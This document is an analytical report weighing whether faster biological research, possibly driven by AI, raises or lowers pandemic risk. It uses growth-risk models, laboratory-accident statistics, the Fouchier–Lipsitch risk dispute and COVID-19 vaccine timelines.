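| ζ | Probability of catastrophe at ten times the pace | Safest pace | Probability at the safest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
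| 1 | 5.8% | As fast as possible | Approaches 4.9% |
| 1.2 | 8.5% | 6.8 times normal | 8.4% |
| 1.5 | 15.5% | 2.5 times normal | 11.2% |
| 2 | 40% | 1.4 times normal | 13.2% |

According to the 2024 abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth*, acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself contributes directly to the danger. The December 2025 revision (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) centres on the growth rate that minimises risk, which its abstract describes as typically positive and possibly high. Below that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so society faces no trade-off between consumption and safety.

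According to passages from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each further increase in pace adds more hazard than the one before. This corresponds to ζ above 1 in the formula above. The pace that minimises risk can then be finite, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

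This claim is more cautious and more useful than a general case for speed, because it allows for going too fast. 2PM concludes from it that slowing technological progress usually increases the total danger, but that doesn't follow, because a safest pace above zero can still be slower than today's. If state risk in the worked example were 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, and ζ were 2, the safest pace would be a little under half the normal one. The result supports faster biology only if biology is currently below the safest pace, and showing that requires estimates of both kinds of risk.

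### Slowing down and stopping for good

Slowing research has a very different effect from stopping it forever, because people still make every discovery eventually. With ζ = 1, they face the same transition risk and more state risk. At a tenth of the normal pace, the 100 units in the worked example would take a thousand years, and the probability of catastrophe would be 65%. A ten-year pause followed by a return to the normal pace would add 0.01 to the cumulative risk. The pause could offset this increase only if people used the time to make later research or existing knowledge safer.

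A permanent stop avoids the later discoveries but leaves the existing state risk in place, so whether it is safer depends on how those discoveries would change state risk. Suppose the world stops at the fiftieth unit and state risk continues to add 0.1% a year indefinitely. Completing the other 50 units would add 7.5% at the normal pace and 3% at ten times that pace. If finishing them ended all danger, stopping would become the riskier choice after 75 years compared with the normal pace, or after 30 years compared with the faster one. If finishing them permanently raised state risk to 0.3% a year, stopping would be safer at every date.

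Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the problem with stagnation by imagining a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. If the world kept being set back this way, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

One reader of Aschenbrenner's draft objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard rate should fall close to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of a man-made existential catastrophe at about 19% over the next century. The reader removed the risks from future AI and unforeseen technologies and reduced the risk from engineered pandemics, which left a total of between 0.3% and 4%.

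A reply in the same discussion pointed out that most of Ord's figure comes from developments he expects later in the century, so it is not today's hazard rate. Suppose today's rate is 1% a century. Most of that probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and little from current research. If existing things account for four fifths of it, stopping growth would lower the rate only to 0.8%.

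The reply is right about today's hazard rate, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A permanent halt would also prevent the future developments that account for most of Ord's 19%. At 0.8% a century, the world would take about 2,600 years to accumulate as much risk as Ord expected in the next hundred. Stagnation makes catastrophe certain eventually, but on these numbers it would be much safer for many generations. The case against stagnation depends on caring about what happens after that, or on the benefits people would give up in the meantime.

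For biology, the answer also depends on which catastrophe we mean. If nobody can yet make a pathogen that kills everyone, as the essay in the first section assumes, the state risk of extinction from biology is close to zero, and a permanent halt would keep it there. Natural dangers would add little to that risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural dangers causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year.

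Halting biological research would not eliminate the risk of a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, because new diseases would still emerge. Clancy's superforecasters implied a risk of roughly 0.05% a year from pathogens that nobody engineered. At that rate, a century without further progress would carry about a 5% chance of such a pandemic, and doctors would have to fight it with today's medicines.

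## Which dangers come from each experiment, and which last as long as the knowledge?

The worked examples in the last section used invented figures for state risk and transition risk. Before looking for real figures, we need to sort biological dangers into these two kinds. A simple test is to imagine that all biological research stopped tomorrow. Transition risk would stop too, while state risk would continue.

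| Danger | If research stopped tomorrow | If research went ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher catches a disease from an experiment | Stops | Happens about ten times as often |
| A vaccine factory or hospital laboratory releases a pathogen | Continues | Changes little |
| A stored sample escapes, or someone steals it | Continues while anyone keeps the sample | Grows as collections grow |
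| Someone misuses published knowledge | Continues | Begins sooner |
| A new disease spreads from animals | Continues | Continues until defences improve |

People usually call the first three of these laboratory accidents, but only infections from experiments rise and fall directly with the pace of research.

### Laboratory accidents

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on a search of journals, databases and news reports. It lists 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental escapes of a pathogen. A single common type of salmonella caused half of the infections, and one American outbreak among microbiology students and laboratory staff accounted for 109 of them. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*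 (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counts 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, including 276 in research laboratories and 227 in clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients.

Many of these accidents had nothing to do with new discoveries. The largest by far happened in 2019 in the Chinese city of Lanzhou, where a factory making an animal vaccine used expired disinfectant and 10,528 people caught brucellosis. This bacterial disease seldom passes between people. Faster research would not have made that accident more likely unless it also led to more factories.

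All these counts are too low. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Canada does, and *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 confirmed exposures there between 2016 and 2022. Most exposures don't make anyone ill, but *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* lists three confirmed infections in 2023 alone, as many as Blacksell and colleagues found for Canada in almost 22 years. One year is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that published reports miss most infections.

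Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, looked only at pathogens dangerous enough to be used as weapons or to need similar safeguards. They list 71 incidents, some deliberate, and call the list an underestimate. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71.

Under-reporting of laboratory infections is a weaker reason to raise estimates of pandemic risk than it first appears. Laboratories can overlook or hide infections, but people would notice a pandemic even if its origin stayed unclear. If there have been ten times as many infections as reported, they have still started at most a few pandemics, so each infection is less likely to start one than if the reported number were correct.

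### The influenza of 1977

The influenza outbreak of 1977, which infected millions, is the best candidate for a pandemic that people caused. The strain was a type called H1N1, which had disappeared in 1957. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they spread, so this one had almost certainly been in storage during the intervening years.

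Researchers disagree about how the virus got out. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced it, and see deliberate use, an accident in weapons-related research and a live vaccine as reasonable explanations. The review of frozen sequences favours a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The virologist Ron Fouchier replies that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories of the time had little containment, so the outbreak is poor evidence about modern high-security laboratories.

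Whichever explanation is right, the danger came from an old sample and grew without any new research. The outbreak mostly affected people under 20, who had been born after H1N1 disappeared and had no immunity to it. The number of people without immunity increased every year that the virus stayed in a freezer after 1957. Smallpox poses a similar problem, because most people born since its eradication have never had the vaccine. In 2014, staff moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in cold storage.

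The outbreak is weak evidence of how often such events happen, because one event in about 50 years is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.05% to 11% a year. The origin of COVID-19 is also disputed, and settling the question either way would shift that range without making it narrow.

### The risk from one laboratory in one year

Because pandemics are so rare, researchers have tried to estimate the risk from its components. In the best-known attempt, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk from work on a virulent, transmissible influenza virus. The US government had just paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause.

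One estimate of the chance that a laboratory causes a pandemic starts with how often laboratory workers become infected. American laboratories registered to handle dangerous agents had recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. The estimate then assumes a chance of between 5% and 60% that an infected worker would start an outbreak that spread worldwide. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% that one laboratory causes a pandemic in one year.

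A second set of records, from a US government institute, showed three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work. That rate gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% a year for each full-time worker, so a laboratory with several full-time workers would be far more dangerous than the first calculation implies.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Their lower figure looks like a mistake. The smallest inputs they list are 24% of 7 billion people infected and 1% of those dying, which gives about 17 million deaths. Their estimate of at least 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year also fits a toll near 20 million.

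Fouchier, who carries out such experiments, used the same infection records in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) but adjusted them for the precautions in his laboratory in Rotterdam. He concluded that the laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby, whose estimate is about 40 million times higher, disputed his adjustments in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

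| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| He counts only infections with viruses, of which there were none, and counts them per person with access | 14 | Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% a year, and some people with access rarely enter |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary, and people sometimes take live material out of containment by mistake |
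| Vaccinating the staff | 3 | Many of the workers in the original records already had vaccines |
| Giving antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest a factor of 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what could happen in people |

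The main weakness of Fouchier's estimate is that multiplying these factors assumes the precautions fail independently. He divides the risk by 500 to account for antiviral drugs and quarantine. But if one infection in ten goes unnoticed, neither helps in those cases, so together they can divide the risk by only about ten. This change alone makes his estimate fifty times higher.

The chance that Fouchier's calculation has missed something is also much larger than one in 33 billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that his precautions don't work for a reason he didn't foresee, and that the risk is then 0.01% a year, the lowest figure in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in ten million a year, which is over 3,000 times his estimate.

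But Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is probably too high for a laboratory like Fouchier's. They applied the record of ordinary laboratories, whose reported infections did not involve viruses, to a specially built one. They agree that a full assessment should give some credit for the extra precautions. If we accept Fouchier's factor of ten for containment and Lipsitch and Inglesby's factor of five to eight for giving off less virus, the risk falls to between one in 50,000 and one in 800,000 per laboratory-year. That is still a guess because, as Fouchier acknowledges, nobody has measured how well the individual precautions work.

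The US government later commissioned a much more detailed assessment from a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the assessment suggested a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this kind of US research would cause a global pandemic. If a quarter of the work takes place in the United States, the worldwide figure is 0.008% to 0.4%. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious as accidents, so including it doubles the range to 0.016% to 0.8%.

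The more moderate estimate above is roughly consistent with this. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories that, as of 2017, were studying bird influenza viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. Fourteen laboratories would have a total risk of about 0.002% to 0.03% a year at the moderate rate, compared with 0.14% to 1.4% at Lipsitch and Inglesby's original rate. The absence of such a pandemic so far is too little evidence to show which rate is more accurate, because even at 1.4% a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be 87%.

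### Knowledge that outlasts the experiment

Once an experiment ends safely, it can no longer cause an accident, but its results remain. In 2011, Fouchier and another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, each reported making a bird influenza virus that could spread between mammals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes how an American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. The journals eventually published them. One fear, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, was that anyone with basic skills in molecular biology and virology could use the results to make a dangerous virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby raise the same possibility and say that many scientists dismiss it without consideration.

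A small annual risk of misuse can eventually exceed the risk of the original experiment. Suppose an experiment carries a 0.05% chance of a catastrophic accident, and its published results then add a 0.001% chance of catastrophic misuse each year. After 50 years, the total risk from misuse equals the risk from the experiment. If the number of people able to use the results grows by 5% a year, and the annual risk grows in proportion, misuse reaches that level after about 26 years. After 50 years, the total risk from misuse is about four times the risk from the experiment.

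The lasting risk of knowledge is a state risk, even though an experiment creates it, because the total depends on how long the danger lasts. In the first version of the example, each such discovery adds an extra 0.05% over 50 years of exposure, but it would add only 0.005% if faster research produced a good vaccine after five years. Counting the full 0.05% as part of the risk of the discovery would treat this state risk as a transition risk and ignore the chance that research shortens the exposure.

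The 0.001% is invented, and no one has a good estimate of the real figure. Past attacks suggest that published knowledge by itself adds little risk. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far more money than most terrorist groups and faced almost no effort to stop it, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Manheim and Lewis say that no terrorist group has ever succeeded with a pathogen of this class. By their account, the anthrax letters of 2001 came from an American biodefence researcher who stole the bacteria from his own laboratory.

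Training and access to samples have so far mattered more than published papers. Both are also state risks, because a scientist keeps dangerous skills for an entire career and a laboratory may keep a sample for decades. If AI began to replace training, papers already published would become more dangerous. The 2025 trial with beginners found at most a modest effect of this kind, but it used models that are now old.

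### Natural pandemics

Natural pandemics are the clearest case of state risk. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years over the last century, which is a chance of a little over 3% a year. Most were far milder than the catastrophes this report is mainly about. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite estimates that the 2009 pandemic killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people through respiratory illness.

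Fouchier concludes from the rate of influenza pandemics that the next pandemic is orders of magnitude more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. His own estimate implies this, but with Lipsitch and Inglesby's original range and 14 laboratories, a natural influenza pandemic is only about 2 to 24 times as likely as one from this research. These comparisons don't measure which pandemic would be worse.

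These figures can replace the invented ones in the last section, at least for pandemics of any size. Natural influenza is then a state risk of 3.3% a year, and accidents in this research are a transition risk of 0.008% to 0.4% per unit of research. I assume that biology would eventually end natural influenza pandemics, and that research ten times as fast would end them ten times as soon. At the higher accident rate, acceleration then raises the total number of expected pandemics only if ζ, the exponent for how strongly the hazard from research responds to its pace, is above about 1.9. At the lower rate, ζ would have to exceed 3.5.

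For pandemics that kill 1% of humanity, the answer is much less clear. The natural risk falls to the roughly 0.05% a year that Clancy's superforecasters implied, while the transition risk depends on how deadly a laboratory virus would be. If every laboratory pandemic killed 1% of humanity and accidents were as frequent as the top of the range, acceleration would be harmful if ζ exceeded just 1.05. At the bottom of the range, the break-even value would be about 1.8.

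Not every laboratory pandemic would reach that threshold. Gryphon Scientific estimated that a pandemic from an escaped natural influenza virus would kill between 4 million and 80 million people, so only the worst case would kill about 1% of humanity. A modified virus might be worse. Lipsitch and Inglesby allow for a virus that kills up to 60% of the people it infects, because about 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu have died. Fouchier thinks that the true rate is far lower because people with mild infections never see a doctor, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would be milder still in people. The case for speed therefore depends partly on how deadly a modified virus would be, which neither side has settled.

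### A few experiments carry most of the risk

Most biology carries almost no risk of a pandemic, although the calculations so far treat every unit of research as equally risky. Lipsitch and Inglesby stress that even almost all research on dangerous pathogens carries almost no such risk, and that experiments designed to create potential pandemic viruses are a tiny part of the field. When the American pause began, only 18 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health may have met its definition. The United States alone had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2008, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, compared with the 14 worldwide that were modifying bird influenza.

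The accident data are similarly uneven. In the count by Blacksell and colleagues, 81% of the infections involved pathogens in the second of four risk groups, which seldom cause serious disease, while three quarters of the escapes involved the more dangerous third group. Laboratories could therefore prevent most infections without greatly reducing the risk of a pandemic.

An average risk per unit of research can therefore be misleading. Suppose the average transition risk is 0.05% per unit, as in the last section, but nine tenths of it comes from a few experiments. Suppose also that ζ is 1, so ten times as many experiments carry ten times the risk.

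| What goes ten times as fast | Ordinary research completed in ten years | Transition risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 units | 0.5% |
| Everything | 100 units | 5% |
| Everything except the risky experiments | 100 units | 0.95% |
| Only the risky experiments | 10 units | 4.55% |

Speeding up everything except the risky experiments produces as much ordinary research as speeding up everything, with less than a fifth of the risk. Speeding up only the risky experiments is almost as dangerous as speeding up everything and brings hardly any of the benefit. On these assumptions, the overall pace of biology matters much less than the pace of the riskiest work.

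This assumes that ordinary research can do without the risky experiments. Fouchier disagrees, arguing that his work helps scientists understand, predict and prevent pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that the money could go to safer research, which might also have unexpected benefits. They also point out a tension in Fouchier's position. If viruses that spread among ferrets are usually harmless in people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for recognising dangerous viruses in nature. If a quarter of such viruses would be dangerous in people, the risk falls to a quarter of the original estimate, a level Lipsitch and Inglesby still consider exceptionally high, and at least three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms. This is a strong reply to the claim that the work is both safe and useful for prediction, but not to the claim that it teaches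 scientists about viruses more generally.

Risky experiments can also be hard to identify in advance. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* suggests that the American advisory board probably didn't know what a problematic paper would look like until it saw the two on influenza. Sometimes the danger comes from outside the planned experiment. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes a student in Singapore who caught SARS in 2003 while working with West Nile virus, because the samples were contaminated. None of his 84 contacts became ill. When SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing the following year, 11 people caught it. A list of risky projects would have included the laboratory in Beijing but probably not the student's experiment in Singapore.

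The risk from knowledge is probably spread more evenly across research projects than the risk from accidents. An accident happens in a particular laboratory, but the ability to misuse biology depends partly on general methods that thousands of harmless projects improve. The essay discussed in the first section makes this argument about extinction-level pathogens. Slowing a few experiments could remove most of the transition risk but leave much of the state risk that future knowledge will create.

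### Are parallel experiments disproportionately dangerous?

As the last section noted, ζ is above 1 if simultaneous experiments compete for safety staff. A rapid expansion could also raise ζ above 1 if new researchers started work before finishing their training. There is very little direct evidence on whether either happens.

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the rapid expansion of research on possible biological weapons after the attacks of 2001. Manheim and Lewis think it plausible that laboratories followed safety standards less closely in the rush, which would put ζ above 1. They also think it plausible that the same accident rate produced more accidents because there was more research, which would put ζ at exactly 1.

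The data cannot separate these explanations, partly because of where the records came from. Of the 71 incidents, 28 date from 2003 to 2006, far more than from any other four years. The Sunshine Project, a campaign group, used public-records requests to obtain accident reports from American universities for those same years, so the peak may only reflect the group's search for records.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of infections to procedural errors, such as poor training or the wrong protective equipment. The student in Singapore had received too little training, and his laboratory kept poor records and had faulty equipment. Rapid expansion would plausibly make such problems more common. But people also make mistakes in laboratories that aren't expanding, so the 69% figure doesn't show that the rate of error rises with the pace of work.

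The long-term trend gives a little evidence in the other direction. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Biology has grown greatly since then, yet Blacksell and colleagues say that infections appear to have become less frequent, possibly because of better practices. They warn that voluntary reporting makes such comparisons unreliable. The improvement also took decades, and may have depended more on time than on the amount of research. If so, doing the same research in a few years would lose much of the benefit.

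The choice of statistic can hide an assumption about ζ. Lipsitch and Inglesby's first estimate is per laboratory, so it implies no increase in risk if existing laboratories do ten times as much work. Their second is per full-time worker, so it implies a tenfold increase if that work takes ten times as many people. The second is the better guide because people become infected while working.

If research went ten times as fast and each experiment became twice as likely to cause an accident, the hazard rate would rise twentyfold, which corresponds to a ζ of 1.3. For ζ to reach 2, each experiment would have to become ten times as dangerous. A doubling of the risk per experiment seems possible in a badly managed expansion, but nothing in the accident records shows a tenfold increase. A ζ between 1 and 1.3 is therefore a reasonable working assumption for laboratory accidents.

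## Do defences and safety rules speed up as much as the dangers?

Most of the calculations so far hold safety efforts fixed. In practice, biologists develop vaccines as well as dangerous knowledge, and governments write rules for both. The safety of faster research depends heavily on whether these protections speed up too.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much it matters whether safety speeds up along with technology, using a counterexample to their own main result. Suppose the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², which shrinks over time whatever researchers do. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), and its total over all time is finite only if k is below 1. An acceleration that raises k from below 1 to above 1 therefore makes certain an eventual catastrophe that might have been avoided.

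If the hazard rate starts at 5% a year and k is 0.5, the probability of catastrophe is 8.6% in the first century and never exceeds 9.5%. If k is 1.5, the probability is 60% in the first century and 95% within a thousand years. The risk rises this much only if technology keeps growing faster. A single leap that left technology ten times as advanced at every later date would multiply the total risk by ten but leave it finite.

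In an example closer to biology, suppose each unit of research, as used in earlier sections, adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual state risk, and protection halves the resulting danger about every 14 years. If research goes s times as fast and protection improves q times as fast, the hazard rate after t years is 0.05% × st × e^(−qt/20), and the cumulative risk is 0.2 × s/q².

| How protection behaves | Probability of catastrophe at the normal pace | At ten times the pace |
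|---|---|---|
| Speeds up as much as research | 18% | 2% |
| Speeds up as much, but starts five years late | 23% | 12% |
| Speeds up as much, but starts ten years late | 28% | 31% |
| Speeds up only threefold | 18% | 20% |
| Doesn't speed up | 18% | 86% |

Acceleration can lower the total risk even if protection speeds up less than research does. In this example, it does so if protection improves more than √s times as fast, which is 3.2 times for a tenfold acceleration. If the danger grew with the square of knowledge, the threshold would be 4.6 times.

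A fixed delay in protection does much less damage than a slow pace of building it. Acceleration still lowers the total risk if protection starts up to about nine years late. A vaccine that takes five years to test will arrive late, but a hundred vaccines can go through testing at once, so protection can still build up ten times as fast. Institutions that can handle only a few problems at a time are more worrying, because they fall further behind every year.

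### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's opposite case lets people choose how much safety to buy. Technology allows a level of consumption A, and a planner decides what fraction x of it people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where α is how strongly technology raises the danger and β is how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The model makes β larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all its growth on safety would become safer.

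At first, people are poor enough to value consumption more than the risk reduction it could buy, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner eventually starts giving up consumption for safety and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have found a similar one in models of pollution. The hazard rate falls fast enough for long-term survival only if extra consumption loses its value quickly (γ, which measures this, must be above 1).

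In one simulation, technology grows at 2% a year. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips just ten years that each carry a risk of about 0.1%. The policy response matters mainly because it makes the total risk finite.

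In the long run, people in this simulation give up more than half of their potential growth for safety. Their consumption grows at only 0.8% a year, and the hazard rate still falls by only 0.4% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is an illustration and not a forecast.

In the model, the whole economy also moves forward together. A ten-year leap makes society 22% richer, and this wealth makes people willing to pay for safety. If AI sped up biology but not the rest of the economy, the dangers would arrive without most of the wealth. The effect of a temporary jump in technology also depends on when it happens. With the simulation's values, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate if the planner has not yet started spending on safety, but lowers it by about 13% if that spending has begun.

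A policy response can also make acceleration safer when the danger comes from experiments. Without one, acceleration raises the total transition risk if ζ, the exponent for how strongly the hazard responds to the pace of research, is above 1. Once society is spending money on safety, the threshold for a brief acceleration rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. The range of 1 to 1.3 that seemed reasonable for laboratory accidents is well below that.

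But the higher threshold depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak caused by any of them. Each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, however, and the same is true of most of the precautions in the last section, such as training, sealed cabinets and supervision. The threshold for laboratory accidents is therefore probably much closer to 1.

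### Would governments choose that well?

Critics reply that the model assumes away most of the problem. One critic of an early draft pointed out that a world that chose its policies as the model assumes would have no nuclear arsenals, and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. A country pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, because pandemics cross borders. Governments also fund dangerous technologies because they fear their rivals, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

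A defender of the model thought neglect of future generations mattered more than poor coordination between countries. That may be true of extinction, where most of the loss falls on people who don't exist yet. But neglect of future generations doesn't explain weak preparation for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, because people alive today would gain enough from preventing one to justify heavy spending.

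Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration, but they argue that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the gains from a richer and more cautious future. That puts the burden of proof on people who want to slow down, which seems too generous to acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample requires only that protection improve at a pace that doesn't depend on what researchers are doing, and many real institutions work roughly like that.

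Some evidence suggests that societies spend more on safety as they get richer. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. This fits the model, although ageing populations would also increase spending on health.

His evidence on research funding bears more directly on biology. In 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divided its money among 107 kinds of disease roughly in line with how many Americans each killed, although no official policy required this. The relative budgets of its institutes changed little between 1980 and 2010. The main exception was the institute for infectious diseases, which grew greatly in the 1980s in response to AIDS and again in the 2000s because of fears of bioterrorism. In 2020, researchers started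 even more trials for COVID-19 than their response to other diseases would predict, given its potential death toll. About 5% of the scientific papers published after May that year were about COVID-19.

This is good evidence that scientists and funders respond to threats, but weaker evidence that protection follows quickly. Doctors first reported AIDS in 1981, but effective drug combinations arrived only in 1996, and there is still no vaccine. The money for defence against bioterrorism also paid for more work with dangerous pathogens. As the last section described, that expansion may have caused more accidents, in which case part of the spending on defence added to the transition risk.

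Funders also responded fastest after people had started dying. Clancy argues that an engineered pandemic that humanity survived would act as a warning, and forecasters in the tournament he uses thought such a pandemic much more likely than one that ends humanity. The warning could reduce the risk of extinction, but it would come too late for the victims of the first pandemic, which could itself kill 1% of humanity.

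Preparedness for disasters is also hard to measure. In 2019, a panel of experts rated countries' readiness for pandemics, but a study that Clancy cites found that almost none of these ratings predicted how well countries coped with COVID-19. Countries tended to do better if their people trusted each other more or their governments were more capable, although neither result was robust. Trust and capable government usually take years to build, and AI models can't supply them by running more experiments.

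### What has to wait for the calendar

The COVID-19 vaccines show which parts of a defence are fast and which are slow. The United States authorised Moderna's vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, long the fastest ever developed, took about four years.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the published genome to a final design | 11–13 January | 2 |
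| To the first dose in a volunteer | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| To the start of the large trial | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| To US authorisation | 27 July–18 December | 144 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342. About four fifths of those days came after the first volunteer received a dose. The large trial had to continue until enough participants had caught the disease.

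The table leaves out the years of earlier research on mRNA and related coronaviruses, without which nobody could have designed the vaccine in two days. Faster science would have brought that part of the defence sooner. Faster research also wouldn't make a virus spread faster, so if research cut the response from 342 days to 100, people would have a vaccine much earlier in the pandemic.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. On Moderna's timetable, the first volunteer would receive a dose on day 65, leaving 35 days for all the trials and the review. Supporters of the mission therefore want researchers to do much of the slow work in advance, by developing and testing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses. AI could help with this preparation in ways it could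 not help with a large trial already under way.

Vaccines also take time to reach people after they are authorised. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised, about nine in ten people in low-income countries had not received a dose. Companies had to build production lines and find raw materials, and governments had to buy doses and deliver them. Stockpiles of masks and drugs have similar limits, since someone has to pay for them years before an emergency and replace them when they expire.

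Some defences, such as air filters and sewage monitoring, work against pathogens that nobody has seen before. They don't need a new design for each pathogen, but someone still has to install them. One reader of *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argued that COVID-19 should have prompted major investments in such defences and mostly didn't. He thought the United States was now less prepared than before the pandemic because health authorities had lost both trust and funding. If he is right, protection can get worse with time, which neither of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases allows.

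Neither extreme case looks right for biology as a whole. Design and laboratory testing can speed up with research, but trials and factories add delays of months or years, and public institutions may not speed up at all. In the example at the start of this section, delays like those for the COVID-19 vaccines would leave acceleration clearly beneficial. But if public institutions set the overall pace, protection might improve less than about three times as fast, which would make a tenfold acceleration harmful.

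### The defenders' lead

Clancy gives another reason to expect faster science to favour defence. New technologies are usually expensive and difficult at first, so governments and large companies can use them years before small groups can. Most people don't want to cause mass death, so the groups that do tend to be small. A team developing a vaccine can recruit openly and ask other experts for advice, while terrorists have to work in secret.

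He turns this into a simple model. Scientific capabilities grow at a rate g each year, and large groups can use them T years before small ones. If large groups defend and only small groups attack, the ratio of usable defensive capabilities to usable offensive ones is (1 + g)^T times the ratio among all discoveries. Faster growth increases the defenders' advantage even if most discoveries are better suited to attack, because defenders then have more discoveries that attackers can't use yet.

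Clancy also considers AI that immediately gives small groups a share x of the capabilities that only large groups would otherwise have. The defenders' advantage then becomes 1 / ((1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x). The figures below are illustrative.

| Growth of capabilities | Defenders' lead | Share that AI opens to small groups | Defenders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 20 years | None | 1.5 |
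| 20% a year | 20 years | None | 38 |
| 20% a year | 20 years | 10% | 8 |
| 20% a year | 2 years | None | 1.4 |

The last row shows the main weakness of the argument. If AI makes both discovery and the spread of technologies ten times as fast, the defenders gain nothing. AI that teaches beginners could shorten the lead in this way.

The model also leaves out attacks by states, which have the same early access as defenders. And even if defenders have 38 capabilities for every one that attackers have, an attack can still succeed if none of the 38 works against it. The model gives a reason to expect faster research to help defence while defenders keep their lead, but it can't show that the benefit is large enough.

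### Can defence go first?

Governments could also try to speed up protection more than dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern speeding up everything together, but they say that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach differential technological development.

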